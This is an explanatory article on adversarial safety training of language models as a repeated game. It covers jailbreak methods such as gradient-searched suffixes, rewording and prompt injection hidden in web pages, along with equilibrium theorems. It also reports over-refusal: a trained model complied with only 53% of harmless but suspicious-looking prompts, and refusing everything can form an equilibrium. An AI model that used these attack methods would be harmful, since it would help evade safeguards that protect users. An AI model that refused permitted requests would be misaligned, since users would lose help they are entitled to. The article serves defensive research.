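# Adversarial training of language models as a repeated zero-sum game

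## The training loop and the game it resembles

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more reliable by training it on inputs that an opponent has chosen to make it fail. Developers of large language models use it mainly so that the models keep refusing harmful requests when attacked. A procedure called the attacker generates prompts meant to draw a harmful answer out of the model, called the defender. The developers retrain the model on the prompts that worked, then attack the retrained model and repeat the process.

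Adversarial training closely resembles a repeated zero-sum game, because the two sides meet again and again and what one gains, the other more or less loses. Game theorists have proved that some of these games settle while others cycle forever. A player who has only ever met one opponent may also end up well prepared only for that opponent. Finding out which of these outcomes occur with language models takes both theorems and experiments, and understanding either requires some vocabulary first.

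### Refusals, and how to count them

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a huge scrape of the internet that includes plenty of objectionable material. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that pairs harmful requests with refusals. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks and defenses, classes refusal training as a model-level defense because it changes the model itself. System-level defenses, such as filters that screen prompts or answers, operate outside the model.

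SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows that the difference matters in practice. An early variant of that OpenAI model, with its outside biological classifiers switched off, rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused them throughout. In one turn of a find-and-fix loop, with human testers as the attacker, SecureBio reported the gap and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task.

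A model that has learned to refuse still needs attacking, partly because refusal training seems to leave the underlying ability in place. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) draws on earlier work to argue that fine-tuning mostly suppresses unwanted abilities rather than removing them. A prompt that gets around the suppression is called a jailbreak. People wrote the early ones by hand, typically by setting up a scenario that misled the model.

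The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Mazeika and colleagues define it for one harmful behavior $y$ at a time. An attack method $g$ produces $N$ test prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the model $f$ answers each one up to a length of $T$ tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), and a classifier $c$ returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behavior and 0 if it does not:

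$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

The classifier $c$ is the judge, and the results depend heavily on it. Early judges only looked for stock phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of 29 strings, such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or the single word "illegal". Under that rule, gibberish counts as a success, and an answer that complies in full but mentions that the act is illegal counts as a failure. Mazeika and colleagues found that with this kind of matching, changing the number of tokens the model generates can shift the success rate by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and trained a language model as the judge, after checking candidate judges on awkward cases such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies.

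These newer judges also make mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues manually checked the verdicts of a different model-based judge and estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks it had marked as successful might have failed. An attack success rate therefore depends on the judge as well as the model and the attack, which makes rates from different judges hard to compare.

The number of tries an attacker gets also matters. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on current models, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons succeeds. In November 2026 that chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts succeeded independently (a rough assumption, since prompts resemble each other), a 1.4% chance per attempt would give an attacker about even odds of succeeding at least once in fifty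 tries.

A developer can push the attack success rate to zero by training a model to refuse everything, so any sensible evaluation also has to count over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index that combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless requests of the same type, giving more weight to the refusal rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows the tension between the two rates. When tested as a software agent without the production system's extra safeguards, the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

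### Training against the worst input

The idea of training on an opponent's inputs is older than chatbots. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, were working on image classifiers, which tiny changes to a picture can fool, and they wrote the problem down as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

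In the formula, $x$ is an input and $y$ is the right output for it, both drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are $\theta$, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ that makes the loss largest, out of a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep this worst-case loss small on average. Mądry and colleagues trace such formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

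If training brings the worst-case loss close to zero, then no change in $\mathcal{S}$ fools the model, whoever makes it. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. For images, a natural choice of $\mathcal{S}$ is a small ball around the original picture, so that every pixel can shift only slightly. Language has no equally natural choice. People can ask for the same harmful thing in endlessly many ways, so $\mathcal{S}$ would have to be something like the set of all prompts that ask for it, and nobody knows how to write that set down.

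The formula also suggests a training loop. To lower the worst-case loss, the trainer finds the worst input for the current weights, takes an ordinary training step on that input as if it were fixed data, and repeats with the new weights. How well this works depends on how well the search finds the worst input. For images, Mądry and colleagues had encouraging evidence. They restarted their search from 100,000 random points around the same picture, and the final losses all fell in a narrow range with no outliers. Their search changed pixels a little at a time in whatever direction raised the loss. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so an attack on a language model needs another way to search.

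### What plays the attacker

One answer is to search over words anyway. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, leave the harmful request unchanged and append a suffix found by computer search, which often reads as nonsense. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), scores a suffix by how likely it makes the model to begin its answer by agreeing, since a model that has begun by agreeing tends to carry on. The search uses the model's gradients, which estimate how a change would affect the score, to shortlist swaps of single tokens. It then tests a batch of these swaps, keeps the best and repeats. GCG obtained 99 of 100 harmful behaviors from Vicuna, an open model. Suffixes found on small open models also worked on commercial models that the researchers could not inspect, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5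 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on the version of Claude available at the time.

Mazeika and colleagues built a complete training loop around GCG, which they named R2D2, and it is a good place to watch a single round. The loop keeps a pool of 180 adversarial prompts. Each prompt $x_i$ comes with a target $t_i$, a text that the attacker tries to make the model produce. A round starts by drawing eight prompts from the pool. In the attacker's half of the round, GCG runs for five steps on each of the eight, against the weights as they now stand, and makes the targets more probable. In the defender's half, the program computes losses on the sharpened prompts and updates the weights. Two of the losses deal with the attack:

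$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t_i\mid x_i)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x_i)$$

The away loss is large when the model gives the target a high probability, so minimizing it works directly against GCG. The toward loss is large when the model gives a fixed refusal a low probability. A third loss, on ordinary helpful conversations, keeps the model useful. The prompts that GCG has improved stay in the pool for later rounds, and every 50 rounds the program resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Training stops after 500 rounds, which took 16 hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

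Five steps of GCG do not come close to finding the worst input. GCG took about 20 minutes to build one adversarial prompt from scratch on a model of this size, which is far too slow for a training loop, so R2D2 keeps a persistent pool of prompts and spreads that work over many rounds. The attacker in Mądry's formula responds perfectly to every change in the defender, whereas R2D2's attacker only makes a small improvement to some old prompts before the defender's next turn.

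A cheaper attacker skips the words and perturbs the model's internal representations. Text does not allow gradient methods to be applied directly, because, as *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) notes, the step that turns text into tokens is not differentiable. Inside the model, however, every token becomes a long list of numbers, its activations, and an attacker can nudge those as easily as pixels. Split the model into a part $f_\theta$ that turns text into activations and a part $g_\theta$ that turns activations into output. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) then states latent adversarial training as

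$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2<6}\;L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)-L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde{y}\big)$$

where $y$ is a harmless answer to the harmful prompt $x$ and $\tilde{y}$ is a harmful one. The attacker's perturbation makes the harmless answer less likely and the harmful one more likely, and training does the reverse. This is very nearly the image formula again, with a proper ball of allowed changes. Each round gives the attacker 16 small steps and the defender four.

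Chatbot users cannot alter a model's activations, so this attacker is a stand-in for real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues reason that models represent things more abstractly in their inner layers than in the text, so learning to withstand changes to those layers may also help against prompts that nobody has thought of. This hypothesis needs testing against actual prompts. Their method clearly takes less computation than R2D2, which by their count needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, compared with nine times as many for theirs.

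The attacker can also be a second language model, trained by reinforcement learning. It writes a prompt, the defender answers, a judge scores the answer, and training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts that scored well. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the two models talk for several turns, and training switches between attacker and defender after a set number of steps. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) puts a KL penalty on both players, which penalizes a model for moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model. The penalty keeps the attacker's prompts readable, which a suffix search does not do.

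OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a learned attacker that the company trained against a commercial product, its browser agent. The attacker uses prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or an e-mail for the agent to follow. Training against prompt injection is related to refusal training but distinct from it, and the loop is the same. Before settling on an attack, the attacker can try a draft on a simulation of the defender, read how the defender reasoned about it, and revise. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently succeed, and by December 2025 it had rolled out one such version to all Atlas users.

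If the attacker sent only harmful requests, the defender could win by refusing everything. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the attacker also rewrite harmless requests to look suspicious. The defender loses points for refusing these, so the attacker can also win by provoking an unnecessary refusal.

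Paulus and colleagues describe the standard procedure as training the attacker, training the defender on the attacker's prompts, and repeating until the process meets some convergence criterion. They warn that alternating like this may be unstable. Whether there is anything to converge to depends on the game.

### A game with two moves a side

A strategy is a complete way of playing. For the defender it is a set of weights, and for the attacker it is a method of producing prompts. A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose for now that the attacker's gain is the attack success rate and the defender's loss is the same number. (Real training is messier, and Paulus and colleagues think that the zero-sum picture is wrong for it.)

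Real players have more strategies than anyone could list. A toy version has two each. The developers can harden the model against optimized suffixes or against rewording, meaning attacks that rephrase a harmful request in ordinary language, and they cannot afford both. The attacker uses suffixes or rewording. The two models are equally good at answering harmless requests, so only the attack success rate counts. The numbers are invented:

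| | Attacker uses suffixes | Attacker uses rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix-hardened model | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Rewording-hardened model | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. Against the suffix-hardened model, the attacker's best response is rewording, which succeeds 60% of the time instead of 10%. In the toy game, the table shows the best response directly. For real models, researchers can only approximate it. One way is to train a fresh attacker for every model under test, as *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does. It trains the attacker on 15 harmful behaviors and holds back 85 others to test whether the attacker's skill carries over.

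A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. No cell of the table is a Nash equilibrium. If the model is suffix-hardened and the attacker uses suffixes, the attacker gains by switching to rewording (0.1 becomes 0.6). The developers then gain by hardening against rewording instead (0.6 becomes 0.2). The attacker gains by returning to suffixes (0.2 becomes 0.7), the developers gain by returning to the suffix-hardened model (0.7 becomes 0.1), and the cycle repeats.

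An equilibrium appears once the players may randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's strategies. The developers might, for instance, keep both models running and send each request to one of them at random. Let $p$ be the probability that a request goes to the suffix-hardened model. Then suffixes succeed at a rate of

$$0.1p+0.7(1-p)=0.7-0.6p$$

and rewording succeeds at a rate of

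$$0.6p+0.2(1-p)=0.2+0.4p.$$

The attacker will choose whichever option has the higher rate, so the developers want that rate to be as low as possible. As $p$ increases, one rate falls and the other rises, so the best choice is $p=0.5$, where the two are equal at 0.4.

Now let $q$ be the probability that the attacker uses suffixes. The attack success rate is $0.6-0.5q$ against the suffix-hardened model and $0.2+0.5q$ against the rewording-hardened one. The two rates are equal at $q=0.4$, where both are again 0.4. At equilibrium, then, the defender uses each model half the time, and the attacker uses suffixes 40% of the time and rewording 60%. The resulting success rate of 0.4 is the value of the game, because the defender can keep the rate from going higher and the attacker can keep it from going lower, whatever the other side does.

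Against an even mix of the two models, suffixes and rewording do equally well, so the attacker has no reason to prefer 40% to any other share. The 40% matters because at any other share, one model would do better than the other, and the developers would gain by shifting requests toward it.

Randomizing makes a large difference here. A developer who must commit to a single model that the attacker can then study does best with the suffix-hardened one, which holds the attacker's success rate to 0.6. Mądry's formula describes this case, in which the attacker chooses after seeing the weights. If the attacker had to commit to a single method first, it could guarantee a success rate of only 0.2. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in finite zero-sum games this gap disappears when both sides can randomize, so the order of moves stops mattering. This holds even if the attacker knows that the developer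 tosses a fair coin, as long as it can't see how the coin lands for a particular request.

### Where the loop can go

Training settles if both players' strategies approach an equilibrium and further rounds change little. In the toy game, the defender would move toward the even mix, and no attacker could gain more than 0.4 against that mix. For a game with suitable rewards, Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium gives a safe answer to every prompt, though the proof does not show that training reaches equilibrium.

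The toy game cycles when each side in turn plays its best response to the other's latest move. The success rate goes 0.6, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1, and then repeats. Each retraining cuts the rate, from 0.6 to 0.2 or from 0.7 to 0.1, but after two retrainings the developers are back to the model they started with. A team that measured only just after retraining would see only the low rates. Cycling is less inevitable in practice than in the toy game, which assumes that hardening a model against one attack undoes its hardening against the other. Real developers can keep old attacks in the training data, and a real model may be able to learn to resist both.

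A defender can overfit to one attacker without any cycling. Suppose the attacker in the loop can only produce suffixes, perhaps because that is the attack the developers know how to automate. The defender moves to the suffix-hardened model and stays there. The success rate in training drops to 0.1 and stays flat, which looks the same on a chart as settling, but an outside attacker who tries rewording succeeds at a rate of 0.6. Mazeika and colleagues saw a milder version of this in R2D2, which improved resistance to every attack they tried but helped less against those that did not resemble GCG. This difference would not have shown up in the training curve alone. They found it by running attacks that the loop had never contained.

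## What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues proved that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely, which is the best reason to want the training loop to settle. They proved this to motivate Self-RedTeam, a training method in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The proof is only a few lines long, but real systems only partly meet its premises.

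The theorem concerns an idealized game. The attacker sends a prompt $x$, the defender returns an answer $y$, and a judge gives the pair a score $r(x,y)$ between −1 and 1. The defender tries to maximize the score and the attacker tries to minimize it. The attacker's strategy $\mu$ is a probability distribution over prompts, and the defender's strategy $\pi$ gives an answer to each prompt. $V(\mu,\pi)$ is the average score when $\mu$ is played against $\pi$.

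### The theorem and its proof

The theorem needs five premises:

- An unsafe answer scores −1, and a safe answer scores at least 0.
- The defender can refuse any prompt, and a refusal scores 0, as a safe but unhelpful answer.
- The judge is right about which answers are safe.
- The attacker can send any prompt, as often as it likes.
- The players have reached a Nash equilibrium $(\mu^*,\pi^*)$.

The conclusion is that $r(x,\pi^*(x))\ge 0$ for every prompt $x$, whether or not the attacker ever sends it.

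The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the defender answers some prompt $x_0$ unsafely. An attacker that sent nothing but $x_0$ would hold the average score down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well as that, or it would gain by switching, so the average score at equilibrium is −1. But a defender that refused everything would score 0 against the same attacker. The defender would therefore gain by switching, which cannot happen at an equilibrium. In symbols,

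$$V(\mu^*,\pi^*)\;\le\;V(x_0,\pi^*)=-1\;<\;0=V(\mu^*,\pi_{\text{refuse}}).$$

The theorem doesn't show whether training ever reaches an equilibrium, but two other papers prove convergence for related games. *Enhancing LLM Safety through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues) proves it for a game between a generator of training data and a safety classifier. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves it for a game between an attacking and a defending language model, but only for the average of each player's strategies over all rounds.

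### How well the premises hold

The judge in Self-RedTeam is WildGuard, a language model that labels whether a prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Suppose that WildGuard mistakes some harmful answer for a safe and helpful one. Equilibrium does not rule that answer out, and may even require it, because the defender gives whatever answer scores best. The attacker won't expose the mistake either. Its reward comes from the same judge, so a harmful answer that the judge misses counts as a defeat for the attacker, and training steers it away from the prompt that worked. (Liu and colleagues found that their safety gains held up under judges that had played no part in training, so such errors probably don't explain their results.)

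The attacker is also more restricted than the theorem assumes, because Self-RedTeam puts a KL penalty on both roles. For an attacker that always sends the same prompt, the penalty is 0.01 times the negative logarithm of the prompt's probability under the original model. If the prompt is a string of 20 tokens that look random to the model, each with a probability of about one in 100,000, the negative logarithm is about 11.5 per token, or 230 in total, so the penalty is 2.3. On the theorem's scale, an attack can gain at most 2, the distance from +1 to −1. The comparison is rough because the rewards used in training have their own scale, but it suggests that such an attacker would not use optimized suffixes even if they worked.

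Self-RedTeam also rewards both roles for keeping to a set format, and rewards the attacker for preserving the intent of the "seed" prompt it rewrites. Liu and colleagues treat these extra rewards as limits on the players' strategies, which keeps the game zero-sum. They conclude that the theorem applies unchanged, so at equilibrium the defender would be safe against every attacker within the limits. Training enforces the limits only through penalties, but they argue that the resulting error is bounded if the penalties are large enough.

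The proof needs a small repair because it relies on a defender that refuses everything, and one of the limits is that the defender must not refuse harmless prompts. The repair is to change only one answer at a time. If the defender answers a harmful prompt unsafely, the attacker will send that prompt, or one that does equally well, as often as the limits permit. The defender then gains by refusing that prompt and leaving its other answers unchanged. The repaired theorem still gives no protection against prompts outside the limits.

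Scoring is rarely as clear-cut as −1 for unsafe and 0 or more for safe. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, and a borderline one gets something in between. In an invented example, a refusal with some useful pointers might score 0.4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.4, while an answer that slightly violates the policy might score 0.9 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.54. A defender that plays perfectly would then choose the answer that violates the policy. The theorem requires every unsafe answer to score below the fallback, and a graded reward does not meet that condition because it is designed to let training treat small mistakes differently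 from large ones.

Real attackers can also hold a conversation. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models a conversation as a tree of moves, in which the attacker sees each reply before choosing the next prompt. A harmless reply, such as steering the user to a related topic, can improve the attacker's chances later in the conversation. Part of the theorem still holds if $x$ stands for the whole conversation so far, since a perfect defender can refuse at any turn, whatever came before. But an attacker may also collect several harmless answers that are dangerous in combination, and the theorem covers that case only if the judge scores the conversation as a whole.

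### Defenders that answer at random

The proof treats the defender's reply to a prompt as a single fixed answer. Language models normally draw their answers at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. For such a defender, the same argument shows only that the expected score on each prompt is at least 0. If the defender answers unsafely with probability $u$, and its safe answers score $s$ on average, this means

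$$(1-u)\,s-u\ge 0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad u\le\frac{s}{1+s}.$$

If no safe answer scores above 0, $u$ must be 0 and the original conclusion holds, but if safe answers score 1, the defender may answer unsafely half the time.

A game with two prompts shows that this can happen at equilibrium. One prompt is a plainly malicious request, for which no answer scores above 0. The other is a question with a good, safe answer that scores +1 and an unsafe answer that scores −1. The attacker always sends the malicious request. The defender always refuses it, which scores 0, and would give each answer to the question half the time. The attacker gains nothing by switching to the question, which also scores 0 on average, and the defender gains nothing by answering the question better, because the attacker never sends it. This is a Nash equilibrium, but a user who asked the question would get the unsafe answer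 half the time.

The problem affects only prompts that the attacker never sends, because the defender would gain by dropping the unsafe answer to any prompt the attacker does send. But the attacker may never send most prompts. Zheng and colleagues show that without a reward for variety, the attacker's strategy converges to the single prompt on which the defender does worst. They therefore reward the attacker for prompts unlike its earlier ones. One version of their analysis rewards entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. With this reward, the attacker gives every prompt some probability at equilibrium, so the defender has to answer every prompt as well as it can. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training one attacker against diverse defenders, which should also help, since different models are unlikely to share the same weakest point.

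Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, close the gap by using a stricter kind of equilibrium. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies must be optimal from every position that could arise, including those that never do. Each prompt is such a position, so the defender has to satisfy

$$\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\in\arg\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\quad\text{for every prompt }x,$$

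and the attacker has to choose the prompts that do best against that defender. The coin-tossing defender fails the test, because it could score 1 on the question and scores only 0.

Under this condition, every answer the defender might give is safe. Let $M(x)$ be the highest score that any answer to $x$ can get. The defender could always give a top-scoring answer, so its average score under optimal play must be $M(x)$. An average can equal the maximum only if every answer with positive probability scores the maximum. Since a refusal or other safe fallback scores at least 0, $M(x)$ is at least 0, and every answer the defender might give also scores at least 0.

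This proof relies only on the defender answering every prompt optimally, not on anything the attacker does. That requirement is very demanding. Wen and colleagues call an exact equilibrium of this kind generally intractable for large language models, and they approximate it by training an attacker and a defender in turn. The defender is trained only on prompts its attacker has produced, so its safety on all other prompts depends on how well that training generalizes.

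### The model that always refuses

The theorem does not guarantee useful answers. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) proves that under the theorem's premises, a model that refuses every prompt can be part of an equilibrium. If the attacker sends only malicious prompts, meaning prompts for which no answer scores above 0, a defender that always refuses scores 0, and no other defender can score more. The attacker has no reason to switch either, because every attacker gets 0 against this defender.

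The same attacker is also in equilibrium with an oracle, La Malfa and colleagues' term for a defender that refuses malicious prompts and gives the most helpful safe answer to all others. The average score is 0 in both cases. Since the attacker never sends a harmless prompt, the developers could not tell from the training scores which of the two defenders they had.

A few harmless prompts would reveal the difference but might do little to correct it. La Malfa and colleagues show that if the attacker moves a share $d$ of its probability to different prompts, any defender's average score changes by at most $2d$. If 1% of the attacker's prompts became harmless, a model that refused everything could gain at most 0.02 by learning to help.

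The reply to this objection is that Self-RedTeam trains on a different game from the one in the theorem. Half of its 26,000 seed prompts are harmless. The attacker rewrites half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. Nor does a refusal always score 0. The defender gains or loses an amount $a$ depending on whether its answer is safe, and an amount $b$ depending on whether it was right to refuse or comply:

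| | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | $a+b$ | $a-b$ |
| Safe answer that is not a refusal | $a-b$ | $a+b$ |
| Harmful answer | $-a-b$ | $-a+b$ |

A model that refuses everything gets $a-b$ on harmless prompts when it could get $a+b$ by answering them. If the attacker could choose freely, it would send such a model only harmless prompts, and the model would then gain by answering them. If half the prompts are harmless regardless of what the attacker chooses, the model gains by answering that half. Always refusing is therefore not an equilibrium strategy in this game. The proof by La Malfa and colleagues is a reason to doubt that the theorem guarantees a useful model, but it doesn't apply to the rewards that Liu and colleagues train with. Wen and colleagues use a refusal reward of the same form.

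With an unrestricted attacker, these rewards also give a stronger guarantee than the theorem does. An oracle would get the maximum score, $a+b$, on every prompt. At equilibrium the defender must do at least as well as the oracle would, so its average score is also $a+b$. The attacker can't lower that average by sending a different prompt, so the defender must score $a+b$ on every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. The defender therefore never gives an unsafe answer, even by chance.

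This reasoning holds only if the judge makes no mistakes and the defender can always tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Real training doesn't meet these conditions. Liu and colleagues trained one Llama model with these rewards but didn't let it reason before answering. It complied with only 53% of harmless prompts written to look suspicious, down from 98% before training.

### One best answer to each prompt

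The oracle is also relevant to whether training cycles, because its strategy is the best one against every attacker. Suppose that the defender sees the prompt before it answers, and that its answer to each prompt can be set separately. Its average score is

$$V(\mu,\pi)=\sum_x \mu(x)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

The attacker controls only the weights $\mu(x)$, and the defender controls only the expected scores being weighted. Whatever the weights are, the sum is largest when each expected score is as high as possible. A defender that gives a top-scoring answer to every prompt therefore does at least as well as any other defender against any attacker, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. A defender that has reached this strategy has no reason to change when the attacker does, so the two players' strategies need not cycle.

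The toy game had no dominant strategy because each of its two models was weak where the other was strong. Suppose that the developers can now build a third model, hardened against both attacks (the numbers are again invented attack success rates):

| | Attacker uses suffixes | Attacker uses rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix-hardened model | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Rewording-hardened model | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Model hardened against both | 0.05 | 0.05 |

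The new model is the best response to both suffixes and rewording, so the developers switch to it once and stay. The attacker can keep alternating between its two methods, but it succeeds 5% of the time with either. The value of the game drops from 0.4 to 0.05, and the developers no longer need to randomize. The new model would still be dominant if it only matched each specialist at its specialty, with attack success rates of 0.1 and 0.2.

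Liu and colleagues argue that both players have to keep learning, because freezing either one breaks the dynamics needed to reach equilibrium. But if a dominant strategy exists, a frozen attacker that sent each possible prompt from time to time would, in principle, train the defender just as well as a learning attacker. Since no attacker can send every prompt, a learning one is useful for finding those on which the defender still fails.

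### What brings the conflict back

A language model produces all its answers from one set of weights, so an update that corrects one answer can spoil others, and a model of limited capacity may be unable to give the best answer to every prompt. In the toy game, suppose that hardening a model against both attacks is less effective against each than hardening against that one alone, and that each attack succeeds against the third model at a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.05. The third model is then no longer dominant, since the suffix-hardened model does better against suffixes (0.1) and the rewording-hardened model does better against rewording (0.2).

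This model is still the best one to deploy, because it limits every attacker to 0.3, while an even mix of the two specialists allows 0.4. It is also in equilibrium with any attacker that uses suffixes between 20% and 60% of the time. But developers who always train the best response to the latest attack will never find it, and will keep switching between the two specialists as before.

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker shares the defender's weights too. La Malfa and colleagues write the combined training update for one exchange as

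$$r(x,y)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the shared weights and each gradient is the direction in which to move them to make a text more probable. If the defender resists the attack, the score is positive, and the update makes the safe answer more likely and the attack less likely. If the attack succeeds, the update makes the attack more likely and the harmful answer less likely. Since both changes act on the same weights, La Malfa and colleagues argue that improving the defender can weaken the attacker, until the model meets only attacks that it can already handle.

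The formula shows that the two changes can interfere but not how strongly. Liu and colleagues ran into a related difficulty and found that normalizing the rewards of the two roles separately was critical for a single model to learn from opposite signals. Paulus and colleagues train two separate models instead, as do Wen and colleagues. La Malfa and colleagues freeze the shared model and train a small set of extra weights for each role.

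Separate weights and extra capacity don't help when a harmful and a harmless request look alike. Suppose a share $h$ of the people who send a particular text mean harm. A full answer scores −1 if the sender means harm and +1 otherwise, which averages $1-2h$, and a refusal scores 0. The defender should answer if $h$ is below one half and refuse if it is above. The best reply now depends on $h$, which the attacker can change, so no strategy is dominant.

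*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with classifiers, which can be restated in terms of requests. Half of all requests are harmful and sit at 0 on a line. The other half are harmless and are split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker can move any request by up to 1, so it can disguise harmful requests as harmless and harmless ones as harmful. The example has two classifiers. Both call 0 harmful, but one accepts only requests near −1 as harmless and the other only those near +1. Against either classifier alone, the attacker can make every decision wrong.

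Choosing between the two classifiers by coin toss lowers the error rate to 3/4, because the attacker has to guess which end of the line the chosen classifier will label harmless. The attacker's best reply is to guess at random, which gives a mixed equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, games of this kind have at least an approximate equilibrium if both sides can randomize.

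If the defender in this example may instead use any classifier, refusing everything is again an equilibrium strategy, even though a wrongly refused request now counts exactly as much as a missed attack. A classifier that calls every request harmful is wrong only about the harmless half, and no attacker can make it do worse. No classifier can do better against an attacker that moves every request to 0.

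Self-RedTeam's training largely excludes harmful requests perfectly disguised as harmless ones. The attacker earns a reward when the judge puts its rewritten prompt in the same category as the seed, so it loses points for a harmful request that passes as harmless. Outside training, such requests are common. For example, Yuan and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3, a model with ordinary refusal training, about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. It gave full technical details when the question was neutrally worded, but refused when a slightly blunter version asked for the same information.

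Their remedy is to train the model to judge its own answer instead of the user's intent. For dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, the model gives general information and leaves out the operational details. Suppose such an answer scores 0.4 whoever is asking. The defender is then guaranteed 0.4, compared with 0 for a refusal. A full answer is better only if fewer than 30% of senders mean harm. The attacker's influence over $h$ therefore matters much less than before. In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that this training made a model safer on dual-use prompts and left it about as safe on openly malicious ones.

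Models do not yet give such answers reliably. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests them on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, and finds that models with good average scores often treat the versions inconsistently. Small changes in wording can flip a model's behavior, and some answers are unsafe even when they stay abstract. Models also sometimes fail to identify a request that calls for limits, or identify it but do not keep to the limits.

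## Whether the game is really zero-sum

The safety theorem for Self-RedTeam assumes that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Paulus and colleagues think this assumption is wrong for safety training because an attacker rewarded this way will look for the wrong failures. Their method, AdvGame, gives the attacker a different goal, so it cannot rely on the many results proved about repeated play that hold only for zero-sum games.

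### The exact condition

Let $u_A(\mu,\pi)$ and $u_D(\mu,\pi)$ be the average payoffs of the attacker and the defender when they play the strategies $\mu$ and $\pi$. The game is zero-sum if

$$u_A(\mu,\pi)+u_D(\mu,\pi)=0\quad\text{for every pair }(\mu,\pi).$$

The zero-sum condition must hold for every outcome, including those that neither side wants, so rivals can compete hard without meeting it. Two shops in a price war, for example, want each other's customers, but both lose money if prices fall far enough. Game theorists call games that need not meet the condition general-sum.

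Some games that are not zero-sum have the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. Suppose that we start with a zero-sum game and subtract a penalty $c_A(\mu)$ from the attacker's payoff and a penalty $c_D(\pi)$ from the defender's. The payoffs now sum to $-c_A(\mu)-c_D(\pi)$. Adding each player's penalty to the other's payoff would bring the sum back to zero. It would not change either player's best responses, and therefore would not change the equilibria, because neither player controls the other's penalty.

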